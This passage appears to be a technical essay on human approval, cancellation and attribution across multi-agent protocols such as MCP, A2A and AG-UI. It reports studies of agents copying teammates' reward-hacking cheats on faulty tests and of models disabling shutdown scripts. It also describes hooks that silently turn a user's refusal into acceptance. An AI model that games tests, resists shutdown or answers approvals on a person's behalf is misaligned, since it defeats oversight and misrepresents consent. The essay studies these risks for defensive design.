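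Some developer tools describe the label differently. The a2a-rust library's documentation defines `ROLE_USER` as an "End-user authored message", which is wrong whenever an agent is the client. MCP also has a user role for messages in a conversation, and *Enum Role*, a page in the documentation for MCP's official C# library, says this role corresponds to a human user. A developer who works with both protocols could easily assume the role means the same in A2A and log the catering agent's message as the manager's consent.

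### How programs come to answer

The developer of an MCP client decides whether its handler for questions involves a person. The example in Model Context Protocol's documentation for the Ruby library asks nobody:

```ruby
client.on_elicitation do |params|
  { action: "accept", content: { name: "Alice" } }
end
```

This is a minimal example, and a fixed answer is useful in a test. But the library allows up to ten rounds of questions by default, so a client with a handler like this could answer all ten before a person noticed.

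The template in Cloudflare's *Agents can respond to MCP elicitation requests* (2026) is safer. Its handler, `forwardToUser`, raises an error until the developer writes the code that shows the question to someone. An agent without a handler doesn't declare support for elicitation.

For A2A, AG2's *Advanced* describes a function called `hitl_hook`, where "hitl" stands for "human in the loop". When a remote agent's task enters the input-required state, the AG2 framework calls this function and sends back the text it returns. In the example, the function reads a line that someone types at a console, but it could also query a database or a model. AG2 also leaves the remote agent's question out of the final response, so a manager who reads only that response would not learn that the agent had asked for input.

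Users can automate answers too. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes hooks, which are scripts or services that run at set moments. One of the two kinds that apply to MCP questions runs before the dialog appears. In Anthropic's example, an issue tracker repeatedly requests a project key, and a script replies `DOCS`. No dialog opens, and the server receives an ordinary `accept`. If debugging is on, the user's local log records that a hook answered.

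The second kind of hook runs after the user has responded and can change the response. It also runs after refusals, and Anthropic warns that a script that doesn't check for them can turn a declined request into an accepted one. The server could not detect the change. Claude Code lets a model make the decision in some other hooks but not in these two, although a script in either could call a model.

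Orchestrating agents, which divide a job among other agents, often answer their questions from what they already know. Quarry Systems' *ADR-0008*, a design record for a system that runs sub-agents, describes a coding sub-agent that can't tell which of two functions to change. The sub-agent "should not guess", so it stops and returns a question. The orchestrator sends the question to a person on Slack, another agent or a database, then restarts the sub-agent with the answer added to its input. This is a sensible way to reach the best-informed source, but the sub-agent can't tell a person's choice from a database entry unless the orchestrator also passes on where the answer came from.

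### When is it legitimate for a program to answer?

Many automatic answers are harmless or better than a person's. The office manager would not want to type the delivery address every week, and a lookup in the company directory is less likely to contain a typing mistake. Whether an automatic answer is legitimate depends on who made the decision behind it, as these examples show:

| Question | Basis for the program's answer | Who decided |
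|---|---|---|
| Where should we deliver? | The company directory | Nobody had to; the answer is a recorded fact |
| May we take a 200-euro deposit? | The manager's rule: "Pay listed caterers up to 250 euros" | The manager, in advance |
| May we take a 200-euro deposit? | The manager seemed keen on the menu | The assistant's model |
| Does anyone have an allergy? | Nobody has mentioned one | Nobody; the answer is a guess |

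The second row is delegation, because the manager had the authority to spend the money, set a rule, and accepted its consequences. The third row has the same outcome, but it would be false for the assistant to report it as "approved by the user", even if the manager would have agreed. The last row is the most dangerous, because a colleague could become ill and the caterer would have a record that someone had ruled out the allergy.

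A rule also has to fit the question. Anthropic's sample script answers only when the project key is the form's single field, and leaves every other form to the user. A script that accepted all questions from the same server would soon answer some its author hadn't anticipated. The manager's rule about deposits has a similar flaw because it doesn't mention refunds, so the assistant should ask before relying on it for a nonrefundable payment.

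Knowing who answered matters more for consent than for a headcount. For a headcount, the manager's employer can reasonably take responsibility for whatever the assistant sends, because it chose the assistant and controls the account. But the payment provider may later have to show that the customer saw the refund terms, and an `accept` is no evidence of that. A company rule that bars people from approving their own requests, as WS-HumanTask does with excluded owners, also can't work unless the system knows who answered.

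A label could identify automatic answers from honest clients. MCP servers should ignore parts of a reply that they don't recognize, so a client could add `"answered_by": "policy"` without breaking a server that follows this advice. A2A messages have a metadata field that could hold the same label. A dishonest client could omit or falsify the label, but most of the automatic answers described above exist for convenience, and their developers would have little reason to hide them.

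### How many questions reach the person?

Small amounts of automation add up along a chain. Suppose a question has to pass through three intermediary agents before it reaches the manager, and each agent independently answers 30% of the questions it receives:

`share reaching the manager = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343`

In this illustrative example, the first agent answers 30% of the questions, the second 21% and the third about 15%, so about 34% reach the manager. There seems to be no published measurement of how often agents in real chains answer for the people they serve.

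The result also depends on whether the agents answer the same kinds of questions. If all three would answer the same easy 30%, such as delivery addresses, the first agent answers those and the other 70% reach the manager. If each would answer a different 30%, only 10% reach the manager. If the agents answer independently, each could answer no more than about 3.5% of the questions it receives for 90% to reach the manager.

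Each company in the chain might consider its own agent cautious because the agent passes on most of the questions it receives. Nobody knows how many questions the agents answered in total unless the agents report which ones they answered. The manager is in the worst position to notice, because they can't distinguish a question that an agent answered earlier in the chain from one that nobody asked.

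### How well do models stand in for people?

Researchers often test agents with models in place of users, which provides some evidence about how a model's answers differ from a person's. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a customer-service agent handles airline and shop requests from a model playing the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models in the customer's role, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks.

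The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with the models. Most general-purpose models made the agent's job easier by giving all the details at the start, staying polite and rarely objecting when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to rate the conversations, it rated the experience higher than the people who had taken part did, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

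Several of these models are now old, but more capable models did not reliably behave more like real users, except within OpenAI's GPT series. The human participants were also playing customers rather than spending their own money. If the same cooperativeness carries over to approvals, a model standing in for the manager would object to a nonrefundable deposit less often than the manager would.

A simulated user may also represent some people worse than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They compared the agent's success with real and simulated users at each level of difficulty. The gap averaged 11.7 percentage points for white American speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. On the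 full set of shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with one model simulating the customer and 75.9% with another.

Simulated users can also disclose too much. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one that offered its phone number before the agent asked. Bias can be harder to notice. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one agent more favorable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and rankings, but three sets of tests for user simulators failed to detect it. A model that answered for the manager and favored one caterer's agent might pass similar tests.

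Permission decisions are more like the deposit example. For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected 14,682 decisions from smartphone users about whether 14 apps could access things like their location or contacts. Participants also wrote 307 short statements of their privacy preferences, which the researchers gave to a model that made the same decisions.

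The model's choices matched the majority's on up to 86% of tasks, but matched some individuals' choices only 27% of the time. Adding a person's privacy statement raised agreement for some people and lowered it for others. When the model and the user disagreed, the user preferred the model's choice 49% of the time after seeing its reasons. The model's choice was also often safer than the user's when an app had no good reason for its request.

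These results support letting a model advise the manager and perhaps make routine decisions. They are less reassuring about a chain of vendors, because Groschupp and colleagues assumed that apps would not try to manipulate the model. In the lunch order, the company that wants the deposit also writes the question, so it could word the question to influence the model's answer.

A model could answer only when it is confident and pass everything else to the person. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) tested a system that predicts which data people will let an agent use. Its high-confidence predictions were 94.4% accurate. Without a person's earlier choices, the system was 66.9% accurate, and one to four examples improved this by 10.8%. At 94.4% accuracy, about one answer in 18 is wrong, which is acceptable for suggesting a menu but probably not for taking nonrefundable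 payments.

### Could answering for the user spread between agents?

Agents that see one another's work may copy one another's shortcuts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade the tricks that would pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

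Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the shared record, and the cheats they saw were almost always marked as rejected. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

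Applying this to approvals is an inference, because Vaid tested only programming tasks, and no agent answered a question on a person's behalf. But something similar could happen in an agent chain if one of the assistant's agents answered a deposit question itself, the payment went through, and the exchange stayed in a log that other agents read. Those agents could take the accepted answer as a sign that they may do the same.

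The model that reviewed other agents' work was very strict, which is encouraging, but the results also suggest that rejecting an improper answer may not be enough if other agents can still read it. Warnings helped more. When the cheat had no label, one message from an honest agent that named the fault and the rule cut the number of cheating agents from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. A host could similarly add a clear note to its log when an agent answers without authority.

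### What could prove that a person took part?

A provider that needs more than the client's assurance can ask for evidence that the answering software can't produce by itself. Four kinds of evidence are available or under development, and they prove different things.

**Checks on a device.** Passkeys rely on Web Authentication, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. Each signed response includes two flags. "User present" means someone made a simple gesture, such as touching a security key. "User verified" means the device also checked a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. If the signed data includes a digest of the deposit request, the response ties that check to that request.

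The response does not identify the person who touched the device, so the provider can't distinguish between people who share a device and its PIN. Like any passkey signature, it also doesn't prove what was on the screen. It reveals fairly little about the manager. The fingerprint stays on the device, and each website gets a different key, so two companies can't use the keys to match their records of the manager. The provider learns when the manager approved, and may learn the device model if it requests it.

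The provider can move the approval out of the assistant to a separate channel, such as its own web page or an app on the manager's phone. MCP's URL mode does this, and an automatic `accept` achieves little in that mode. If a Claude Code hook accepts a link on the user's behalf, the page never opens, and the server can detect that nobody has completed the payment.

A completed page shows that the steps were finished using the manager's signed-in account, but it shows that a person finished them only if the page also includes a device check. The provider learns the manager's account, internet address and time of visit. In the lunch order, the manager may have no account with the caterer's payment provider and would have to create one, giving personal details to a company they never chose to deal with.

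**Signed payment mandates.** Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give merchants and banks evidence of what a buyer had authorized an agent to buy. Its first version defined three signed records, called mandates:

- A cart mandate covers a purchase that the buyer approves in person. The merchant signs the exact items and price, and the buyer authorizes them with a key on their device.
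- An intent mandate covers a purchase made while the buyer is away. The buyer signs conditions in advance, such as which merchants the agent may use, whether the purchase must be refundable and when the permission expires.
- A payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank. It states that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present.

The intent mandate lets others check what a person has delegated. On Monday, the manager could sign a mandate that allows only refundable purchases for Friday's lunch. It wouldn't cover the nonrefundable deposit, so the assistant would have to go back to the manager, and the caterer could see why.

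A mandate proves that the holder of a key signed certain terms. The statement that the buyer was present is only as reliable as the device check behind it. AP2 covers only payments, so it doesn't apply to a request to delete files. It also reduces privacy by creating a lasting record. A merchant may receive the buyer's wishes in plain language, and the bank learns that an agent made the purchase.

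A **personhood credential** lets someone show a website that they are a real person without saying who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and many co-authors set out the idea in a 2024 paper. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each website, and neither the websites nor the issuer can link those pseudonyms.

This credential would be useful against one person running thousands of fake accounts. It proves much less about an approval, because it shows only that a real person obtained it at some point. It doesn't show that this person is present now, saw the question or is allowed to spend the company's money. Using the credential reveals very little about the person, but obtaining one may require identity documents or a biometric scan. People who can't or won't provide these could lose access to services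 that require the credential.

Requiring a person's presence for every answer would also rule out legitimate delegation, because a program applying the employer's spending rule could not pass a presence check. For a routine purchase, a signed rule with a limit and an expiry date is better evidence of the manager's wishes than a hurried touch on a sensor. For the nonrefundable deposit, the best option is probably the provider's own page with a device check tied to the amount, the payee and the refund terms. A personhood credential would add little there, because any real person could hold one, and the provider needs an answer from someone with authority over this money.

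## Can a user follow, stop or redirect work that several agents share?

Proof that the manager approved an action does not help if the action was a mistake. Suppose the office has moved, and the manager asks the assistant to put the new address in the company's 1,200 supplier records. The assistant's agent delegates the job to a data-cleaning company's agent, which delegates the record changes to the database vendor's agent. The vendor's agent changes one record every two seconds, so the job takes 40 minutes. One minute in, the manager notices that the house number is wrong. The manager now needs to find out how many records have changed, stop the remaining changes, and get the correct address to the vendor's agent.

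### Following an MCP call

A client that wants progress reports on an MCP request includes a progress token, an identifier it chooses. While the server works, it may send notifications like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/progress",
  "params": {
    "progressToken": "addr-1",
    "progress": 30,
    "total": 1200,
    "message": "Updated 30 of 1,200 suppliers"
  }
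}
```

According to Model Context Protocol's *Progress* (2026), the server decides whether and how often to send progress notifications, and it may leave out the total. The `progress` number must increase each time, but the server's developer decides what the number measures. A server that counted attempted writes could report 1,200 of 1,200 after half of them had failed.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* explains that each notification also belongs to a single request. If the data-cleaning agent calls the database vendor over MCP, it receives the count of records and has to write its own report for the assistant. That report could reduce "30 of 1,200" to "step 2 of 3", leaving the manager unable to tell whether 30 or 900 suppliers had the wrong address.

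MCP's official Tasks extension handles long jobs by letting the server answer a tool call with a task identifier. The client then calls `tasks/get` repeatedly until the job ends. The server alone decides which calls become tasks, and it may create them only for clients that support the extension. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the extension's text from June 2026, lets the server suggest a polling interval, which is five seconds in its examples. If both hops in the address job polled at that rate, the count on the manager's screen could be ten seconds old, or five records behind. A client can also subscribe to updates, but the server doesn't have to send them.

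A task has a free-text status message but no field for a count, and the June text does not allow ordinary progress notifications for tasks. A server that turns a call into a task therefore has to report progress in the message, for example as "30 of 1,200", which the host cannot reliably turn into a progress bar.

The client also needs to save the task identifier. The 2026-07-28 revision removed the method for listing tasks, partly because a badly restricted list could reveal one client's tasks to another. If the client crashes before saving the identifier, it can't follow or cancel the task.

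When a task needs input, the reply to `tasks/get` includes every open question, and the client answers with `tasks/update` instead of repeating the tool call. The server can never reuse a question's key within a task, so a late "yes" to an old price cannot count as agreement to a new one, which is possible in A2A. Unlike in AG-UI, the server may also accept some answers while others are still missing.

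### Following an A2A task

Section 3.5 of the specification from A2A gives clients three ways to receive updates:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Polling | The client asks for the task's current state | The client learns of a change only when it next asks |
| Streaming | The agent sends events over an open connection | The client can miss messages while disconnected |
| Webhooks | The agent sends each update to a web address the client registered | The agent may give up after repeated failures |

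Every agent supports polling, while streaming and webhooks are optional. Several clients can stream the same task, and all must receive the same events in the same order. A colleague in the IT department could therefore watch the address job from a different application, if the agent gave them access.

A client that reconnects to a stream first receives the task's current state, but it may not receive the messages it missed. Suppose the database agent reports that it is skipping 12 locked records while the manager's laptop is asleep. When the laptop wakes, the screen shows that the agent is working but doesn't mention the skipped records. This is a practical reason for A2A's rule against relying on messages for critical information. The agent should list the skipped records in an artifact (A2A's term for a result attached to the task), which the client can fetch at any time.

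Webhooks have a similar problem. The agent must try to deliver each update at least once, but retries are optional, so an update may never arrive. If the agent does retry, the same update can arrive twice. A careful client would still poll from time to time, and it would ignore duplicates so that it doesn't, for example, count the same 12 skipped records twice.

Status messages are optional, so an agent that reported only "working" for all 40 minutes would still follow the specification.

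### What does a cancel request guarantee?

No protocol here guarantees that pressing Stop ends the work.

| Work | How the client asks | What the specification requires | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP request | It closes the HTTP stream, or sends a notice to a local server | The server must treat a closed stream as a cancellation, and should then stop | Nothing |
| MCP task | `tasks/cancel` | The server must acknowledge the request | Only that the request arrived, unless it keeps polling |
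| A2A task | Cancel Task | The agent must attempt to cancel | The task's updated state, or an error |
| AG-UI run | The developer decides | An agent that stops a run on purpose must report it as cancelled | The cancelled outcome, if the stream is still open |

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) lets a server ignore a cancellation if it does not recognize the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. Over HTTP, the server also can't distinguish a deliberate stop from a lost connection, so a Wi-Fi failure has the same effect as pressing the Stop button.

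After a cancellation, the server should send no response, and the client should ignore any that arrives anyway. This keeps the software simple, but if the database agent finished a batch just before the stop arrived, the client may discard its report of the changed records. In the Agent Client Protocol, an agent or editor that supports cancellation must still respond to the original request. The protocol's version 2 draft specifies the normal response if the work had already finished.

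The code that does the work also has to check for a stop. According to Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, MCP's official Ruby library does not forcibly end a tool, so the tool's developer has to write code that checks for a cancellation and exits early. Without that check, a tool could change all 1,200 records after the manager had pressed Stop.

Cancelling a Model Context Protocol (MCP) task is even less informative. The server acknowledges the request but does not have to stop the work. The task may stay in the working state for a while and then end as completed. The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, in which case the host never finds out how the task ended. The format has a `result` field for completed tasks and an `error` field for failed ones, but neither for cancelled ones, so the server would have to use the free-text message to describe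 any records it had already changed.

A2A gives the client more information when it cancels a task. The agent returns the updated task, which can include artifacts from completed work, or an error if the task has already ended. Google Cloud's *Method* page for cancelling A2A tasks adds that, if the agent supports cancellation, the client should expect no more updates afterward.

AG-UI forbids an agent from reporting a deliberately stopped run as a success, since the application would then present partial work as complete. But the protocol has no message for stopping an agent. AG-UI's *HTTP agent* describes a function in the official client library, `abortRun()`, that cancels the application's HTTP request, but the effect on the agent depends on the server.

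The AG-UI server in trpc-group's Go framework for building agents keeps the agent running after the connection closes. By default, it allows up to an hour, which is enough to finish all 1,200 records. The framework has a separate cancel route, but the developer has to connect the Stop button to it. trpc-group warns that when a service runs many copies of the server, the cancel request must by default reach the copy doing the work. Any other copy usually returns a "not found" error.

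An application that closes its own connection cannot receive the cancelled outcome either. AG-UI's *Transports*, from the September draft of version 1.0, calls this a truncated run and notes that the agent may have kept working. The application must not report such a run as successful. An accurate screen would tell the manager that the connection had closed and the agent might still be working.

Older software can make a stopped run look successful. CopilotKit's code in *finalize events*, which predates AG-UI 1.0, fills in missing events after a stop. It marks each tool call without a result as "stopped" and then adds a `RUN_FINISHED` event without an outcome, which a version 1.0 application treats as success. A tool marked "stopped" may still have acted, for example by sending an email before its result could arrive.

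A stop can also fail because a model interferes with it. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple problems on a computer that was due to shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script, even when their instructions told them not to interfere, and the highest rate of sabotage was 97%. The study tested models from 2025, and only as single agents rather than in chains. Still, developers should enforce a stop in ordinary code that the model cannot edit, for example by cutting off its access to tools.

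### Does a stop reach the other agents?

Even if the assistant's agent stops at once, the database agent keeps writing until a stop reaches it too. None of the four protocols requires an agent to cancel work it has delegated. The Agent Client Protocol came closest in a March 2026 draft, which required any program that supported cancellation to cancel "all nested activities". The stable text changed that "MUST" to "MAY", and the version 2 draft has the same wording as the stable text. Support for cancellation is also optional, since a program that can do only one thing at a time may not be able to react.

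An A2A cancellation applies to one task. The assistant can cancel the task it gave to the data-cleaning agent, but it normally doesn't have the database agent's task ID or permission to cancel that task, so only the data-cleaning agent can pass the cancellation on to the database agent.

Passing it on takes time. Suppose each of the three agents checks for a stop only between steps, and a step can last up to 20 seconds. In the worst case, the stop reaches each agent just after it has begun a step:

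`longest delay = 20 + 20 + 20 = 60 seconds`

`further writes = 60 ÷ 2 = 30`

The manager pressed Stop after 30 records, so up to 60 suppliers could end up with the wrong address. If the stop reaches each agent at a random point in a 20-second step, the average delay is 30 seconds, which allows 15 more writes. Small changes to the software make a large difference:

| Design | Longest delay | Further writes |
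|---|---|---|
| Every agent checks between steps | 60 seconds | 30 |
| The database agent checks before every write | 42 seconds | 21 |
| The other two agents also forward the stop at once | About 2 seconds | 1 |
| The data-cleaning agent never forwards the stop | Until the job ends | 1,170 |

An agent can forward a stop before finishing its current step, because the program that runs the model can send the cancellation while the model is still generating text or waiting for a tool. The last row is the most serious case, because the assistant could show the manager that the task was cancelled while the database agent worked through the remaining 1,170 records.

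A screen can mislead in a similar way when one agent runs several jobs. Agent Client Protocol's *Prompt lifecycle* requires an agent to report that it is idle when its main work ends, even if background work continues. An editor that then displayed "everything has stopped" would be wrong if background work were still running.

### Changing the instructions partway through

The manager doesn't really want to abandon the address job, only to correct the house number. The options depend on the protocol, and all of them leave some choice to the receiver:

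| Method | What the receiver may do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message to a working A2A task | Refuse further messages | The agent accepts the message but doesn't change its plan |
| Call `tasks/update` on an MCP task | Ignore anything that doesn't answer an open question | The client can't send a correction the server didn't ask for |
| Cancel the work and start again | Keep working despite the cancellation | The old and new jobs run at the same time |

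A2A is the most flexible of these. A client can send additional instructions to a task in progress, and agents "MAY" accept them (section 3.3.3). A receipt for the message doesn't show that the new address has reached the database agent, because the data-cleaning agent has to forward the address.

A correction to a quantity is also safer if it states the new total rather than the change, because A2A agents may use a message's identifier to detect duplicates but don't have to. Suppose the manager tells the caterer "six fewer lunches", the connection fails and the assistant resends the message. An agent that applied it twice would reduce the order from 30 to 18. "Make it 24 lunches" would give the right number however many times it arrived.

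An MCP server can receive a correction only if it has requested input. Its developer could have the server pause after the first ten suppliers and prompt the manager to check the new address. The manager could then change it, but this would interrupt them once.

Stopping and restarting works with any protocol, but it depends on cancellation, which the protocols only weakly guarantee. If the assistant cancels the lunch order for 30 and immediately places one for 24, the caterer might deliver 54 lunches. The assistant should wait until the first task reaches a final state, and if that state is "completed", it should ask the manager before ordering again. In A2A, the new task can refer to the old one by its identifier, so the manager may not have to repeat the allergies and the delivery time.

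The Agent Client Protocol's designers are working on a way for users to correct an agent during a job. Version 1 treats a prompt and all the work it starts as one turn. The *ACP v2 draft* separates them, partly so that users can queue messages or steer the agent while it works. A GitHub discussion, *Proposal: session/inject for mid-turn queue + steer*, describes how this could work. A queued message would wait until the agent was idle, while a steering message would arrive at the earliest safe point, after any tool call in progress had finished. The user could not withdraw a steering message once the model had received it.

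Models also have to use late corrections well. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models while they worked on mathematics and programming problems. When new information arrived late in a model's reasoning, performance fell by up to 60%. Some models treated the correction as doubtful, and others stopped reasoning under time pressure and gave wrong answers. Newer models may do better, and the study did not test agents that delegate to one another. For the supplier records, stopping the job and restarting it with the right address would be safer than trusting the agent to combine two conflicting addresses.

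### Deadlines that travel with the work

In distributed systems, where programs on many machines handle one request, deadline propagation partly addresses the problem of stop requests that never arrive. Each program passes the next one the amount of time left. gRPC, a widely used system for calls between programs, can do this automatically in some programming languages.

Suppose the assistant allows 300 seconds for a first batch of suppliers. It spends 20 seconds planning and passes on a limit of 280 seconds. The data-cleaning agent spends 30 seconds and passes on 250. The database agent stops when its time runs out, after at most 125 writes, even if nobody forwards a cancellation. Each agent passes on a duration rather than a time of day, so the companies' clocks do not have to agree.

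A deadline limits the damage, but the manager would notice the mistake after 30 records and still have to wait for the deadline to pass. A deadline can also interrupt good work. The full job needs 40 minutes, so the assistant would have to split it into batches. The time a person spends thinking also counts toward the limit, so a five-minute limit would usually expire while the manager was in a meeting.

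The agent protocols give little support for setting a deadline on work that several agents share. MCP recommends timeouts, but they only limit how long the client waits before it cancels, and the client does not send the server the remaining time. An MCP task has a lifetime, but the server sets it to control how long the task is kept. A2A can run over gRPC, but a gRPC deadline covers a single call, and an A2A task can continue after the call that created it has ended.

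Individual products do have limits. The server from trpc-group stops a run at the request's deadline or the server's limit, whichever comes first. Docker lets developers set a budget for an agent's model use. According to Docker's *API server*, delegated work draws on the same budget if it runs in the same live system. The budget does not cover external agent software, and the counters reset to zero when the server restarts. A company can therefore limit its own agents fairly easily, but it can limit another vendor's agent only if that agent cooperates.

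### Undoing what has already happened

Cancelling a job prevents future steps but doesn't undo completed ones. A database transaction can be undone as a whole, but it rarely covers several companies' systems. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed an alternative in *Sagas* (1987). The developer divides a long job into steps and writes a compensating transaction for each step, a new action that counteracts it. If the job stops after the third step, the system runs the compensations for steps three, two and one, in that order.

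For the lunch order, the steps could be:

| Completed step | Compensation | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve Friday's delivery slot | Release the slot | The caterer may have turned another customer away |
| Take the 200-euro deposit | Refund it | The terms may not allow a refund |
| Email the menu to 30 colleagues | Send a correction | Some colleagues have already read the first email |

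An agent should therefore leave the steps that are hardest to reverse until last. If the assistant asks colleagues to confirm their attendance before the caterer takes the deposit, a late change costs less.

The database agent can save each supplier's old address before overwriting it. Restoring that address is risky if someone has edited the record since. A supplier might have corrected its own house number, and restoring the old record would replace the right address with last year's. The agent should restore a record only if it still contains the value the agent wrote.

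Compensation also takes time and needs permission after the manager presses Stop. The database agent may need credentials that have since expired, and the compensation can fail. In A2A, a canceled task accepts no further messages, so the agent should either finish the compensation before reporting the task as canceled or do it in a new task. Otherwise the client might stop watching before the compensation is complete.

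Pressing Stop does not tell the agents whether to keep, reverse or correct what they have done, and none of the standard cancel messages has a field for that choice. In the address example, restoring the old address in the 60 records would be wrong because the office has moved. The manager needs the agents to stop, list the 60 records and correct the house number in each.

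## What survives when a question and its answer cross several vendors' agents?

In the address job, a Stop command could fail to reach agents further down the chain. A question from the far end of a chain has to travel up to the person, and the answer back down. At each hop, an agent may have to translate them into a different protocol.

Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to merge duplicate customer records. The assistant delegates the job over A2A to a data company's agent. That agent calls an MCP server belonging to a third company, which stores the records. The server requires confirmation before it deletes anything.

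### The question on its way up

The data agent finds three records for the same bakery and calls the records server:

```json
{
  "name": "merge_customers",
  "arguments": {
    "keep": "C-1041",
    "merge": ["C-2210", "C-3387"]
  }
}
```

The tool moves orders and loyalty points to C-1041 and then permanently deletes the other two records. The server ends the call with an `input_required` result, which includes a form with the text "Permanently delete C-2210 and C-3387?" and one yes-or-no field. The attached request state expires after five minutes.

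No information has been lost so far, because the data agent wrote the arguments, has the form and can identify the server it called. Model Context Protocol also recommends that servers identify themselves in every result.

The data agent has no screen, so it pauses its A2A task, and its developer has to choose between the auth-required and input-required states. Auth-required covers human approval of destructive actions, but by default the approval arrives outside the A2A messages. Input-required fits more easily because the records server needs an ordinary form reply.

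Neither state has a field for a form. In section 6.8 of the A2A specification, a client attaches a JSON schema to a message, but the schema describes the format the client wants for its results. The data agent's developer may just write a sentence, which can be very vague. In an example from MuleSoft, whose gateway software can check A2A traffic, a paused task carries a message that would be true of any task in this state: "To continue this task, additional authorization is required."

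The assistant's agent then ends its AG-UI run with an interrupt. It can attach a schema for the answer only if it received one. It can link the question to a tool call, but the call in its own event stream is the one that delegated the task, with an argument such as "merge duplicate customers". The manager may therefore see "The data agent needs confirmation" above two buttons, with no mention of deletion.

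MCP requires the client to show the user which server is asking. Here the client is the data agent, which has no user interface, and A2A does not pass that duty on to the assistant. A conscientious developer could forward the details in a structured part of the A2A message:

```json
{
  "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-4",
    "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
    "parts": [
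      { "text": "The records service asks whether to permanently delete two customer records." },
      { "data": {
          "askedBy": "records.example",
          "tool": "merge_customers",
          "arguments": { "keep": "C-1041", "merge": ["C-2210", "C-3387"] },
          "answerSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "approved": { "type": "boolean" } }
          }
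      } }
    ]
  }
}
```

A2A allows this message, but the field names inside `data` are invented, so the assistant's developer would have to know them in advance. The deadline is missing because the server sealed the expiry time inside the request state, which clients such as the data agent must not read.

### The answer on its way down

If the manager approves, the host sends a `resolved` answer containing `approved: true` over AG-UI. The assistant's agent turns this into an A2A message, perhaps just "Yes". The data agent interprets the message, fills in the MCP form, attaches the request state and repeats the call.

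The difference between dismissing a question and refusing it is harder to translate. If the manager closes the window, the host may report the AG-UI question as `cancelled`. MCP also separates `cancel` from an explicit `decline`, but the A2A message in between has neither value. If the assistant writes "The user did not approve", the data agent will probably choose `decline` and report a decision the manager never made.

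Correcting a request requires an extra round of confirmation. Suppose the manager knows that C-3387 belongs to the bakery's sister shop and wants to merge only C-2210. The server's form has a single box, so the data agent has to decline and make a new call with one record. If the server tied the old request state to the original arguments, the agent can't reuse that state. The server then asks for confirmation again, so the manager has to answer a second question about a change they requested.

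*Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026), an Internet-Draft, would require protocols to support at least three answers to an authorization request: approve, deny, and approve with modified parameters. The request would also have to describe both the action and its effect. With those rules, the manager could remove C-3387 in the original reply. However, the draft lists requirements for future protocols, so developers can't implement it as a message format.

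### What each hop keeps

The table shows what happens to six pieces of information. "Preserved" means the receiving side gets the information without any special agreement. "Optional" means the specification provides a way to include it, but an implementation may leave it out. "Lost" means the specification has no field for it. The first four items travel up with the question, and the last two travel down with the answer.

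| Information | MCP: records server and data agent | A2A: data agent and assistant | AG-UI: assistant and screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originator | Preserved; the data agent knows which server it called | Lost | Lost |
| Exact arguments | Preserved; the data agent wrote them | Lost | Optional; the question can point to a tool call |
| Answer schema | Preserved in the form | Lost | Optional; `responseSchema` |
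| Deadline | Lost; the expiry is sealed in the request state | Lost | Optional; `expiresAt` |
| Answerer | Lost | Lost; `ROLE_USER` only means the client | Lost |
| Permission scope | Optional; the server can tie the approval to the call | Lost | Lost |

The entries marked "lost" result from the specifications, while an "optional" item is missing only if an implementation omits it. Developers can work around the losses with free text or private fields, as in the example above. But under the A2A specification, software should ignore fields it does not recognize, so a private field helps only if both vendors have agreed on it.

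A2A loses all six, mainly because it is the most general of the three protocols and leaves message content to the agents. The losses are worse because A2A sits in the middle of this chain. AG-UI has fields for a schema and a deadline, but the assistant can't fill them with information it never received.

There seems to be no standard mapping among the three protocols. A2A's rules for relaying an authorization request cover relays between A2A tasks, but not a question that started as an MCP form. AGNTCY points out a similar mismatch with MCP's Tasks extension, where one approval could appear as `input_required` on an MCP hop and `auth-required` on the next A2A hop. It says a shared profile would have to reconcile this "one decision under two names".

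T-Systems uses AG-UI between users and agents, A2A between agents, and MCP for tools. It also lists a "governed execution" extension to A2A as required. Under section 3.3.4 of the A2A specification, an agent that requires an extension must return an error to a client that doesn't declare support for it. A required extension can therefore prevent silent losses, but it excludes other vendors' agents until their developers add support.

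### Five minutes to answer

The records server's five-minute limit comes from a real example. Caldeira (2026), in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*, describes a demonstration in which an agent proposes a database change that would delete old user data. The server asks for confirmation and issues a signed request state that lasts five minutes. That is reasonable for an operator sitting at a terminal, but the limit also has to cover the time the question spends in transit:

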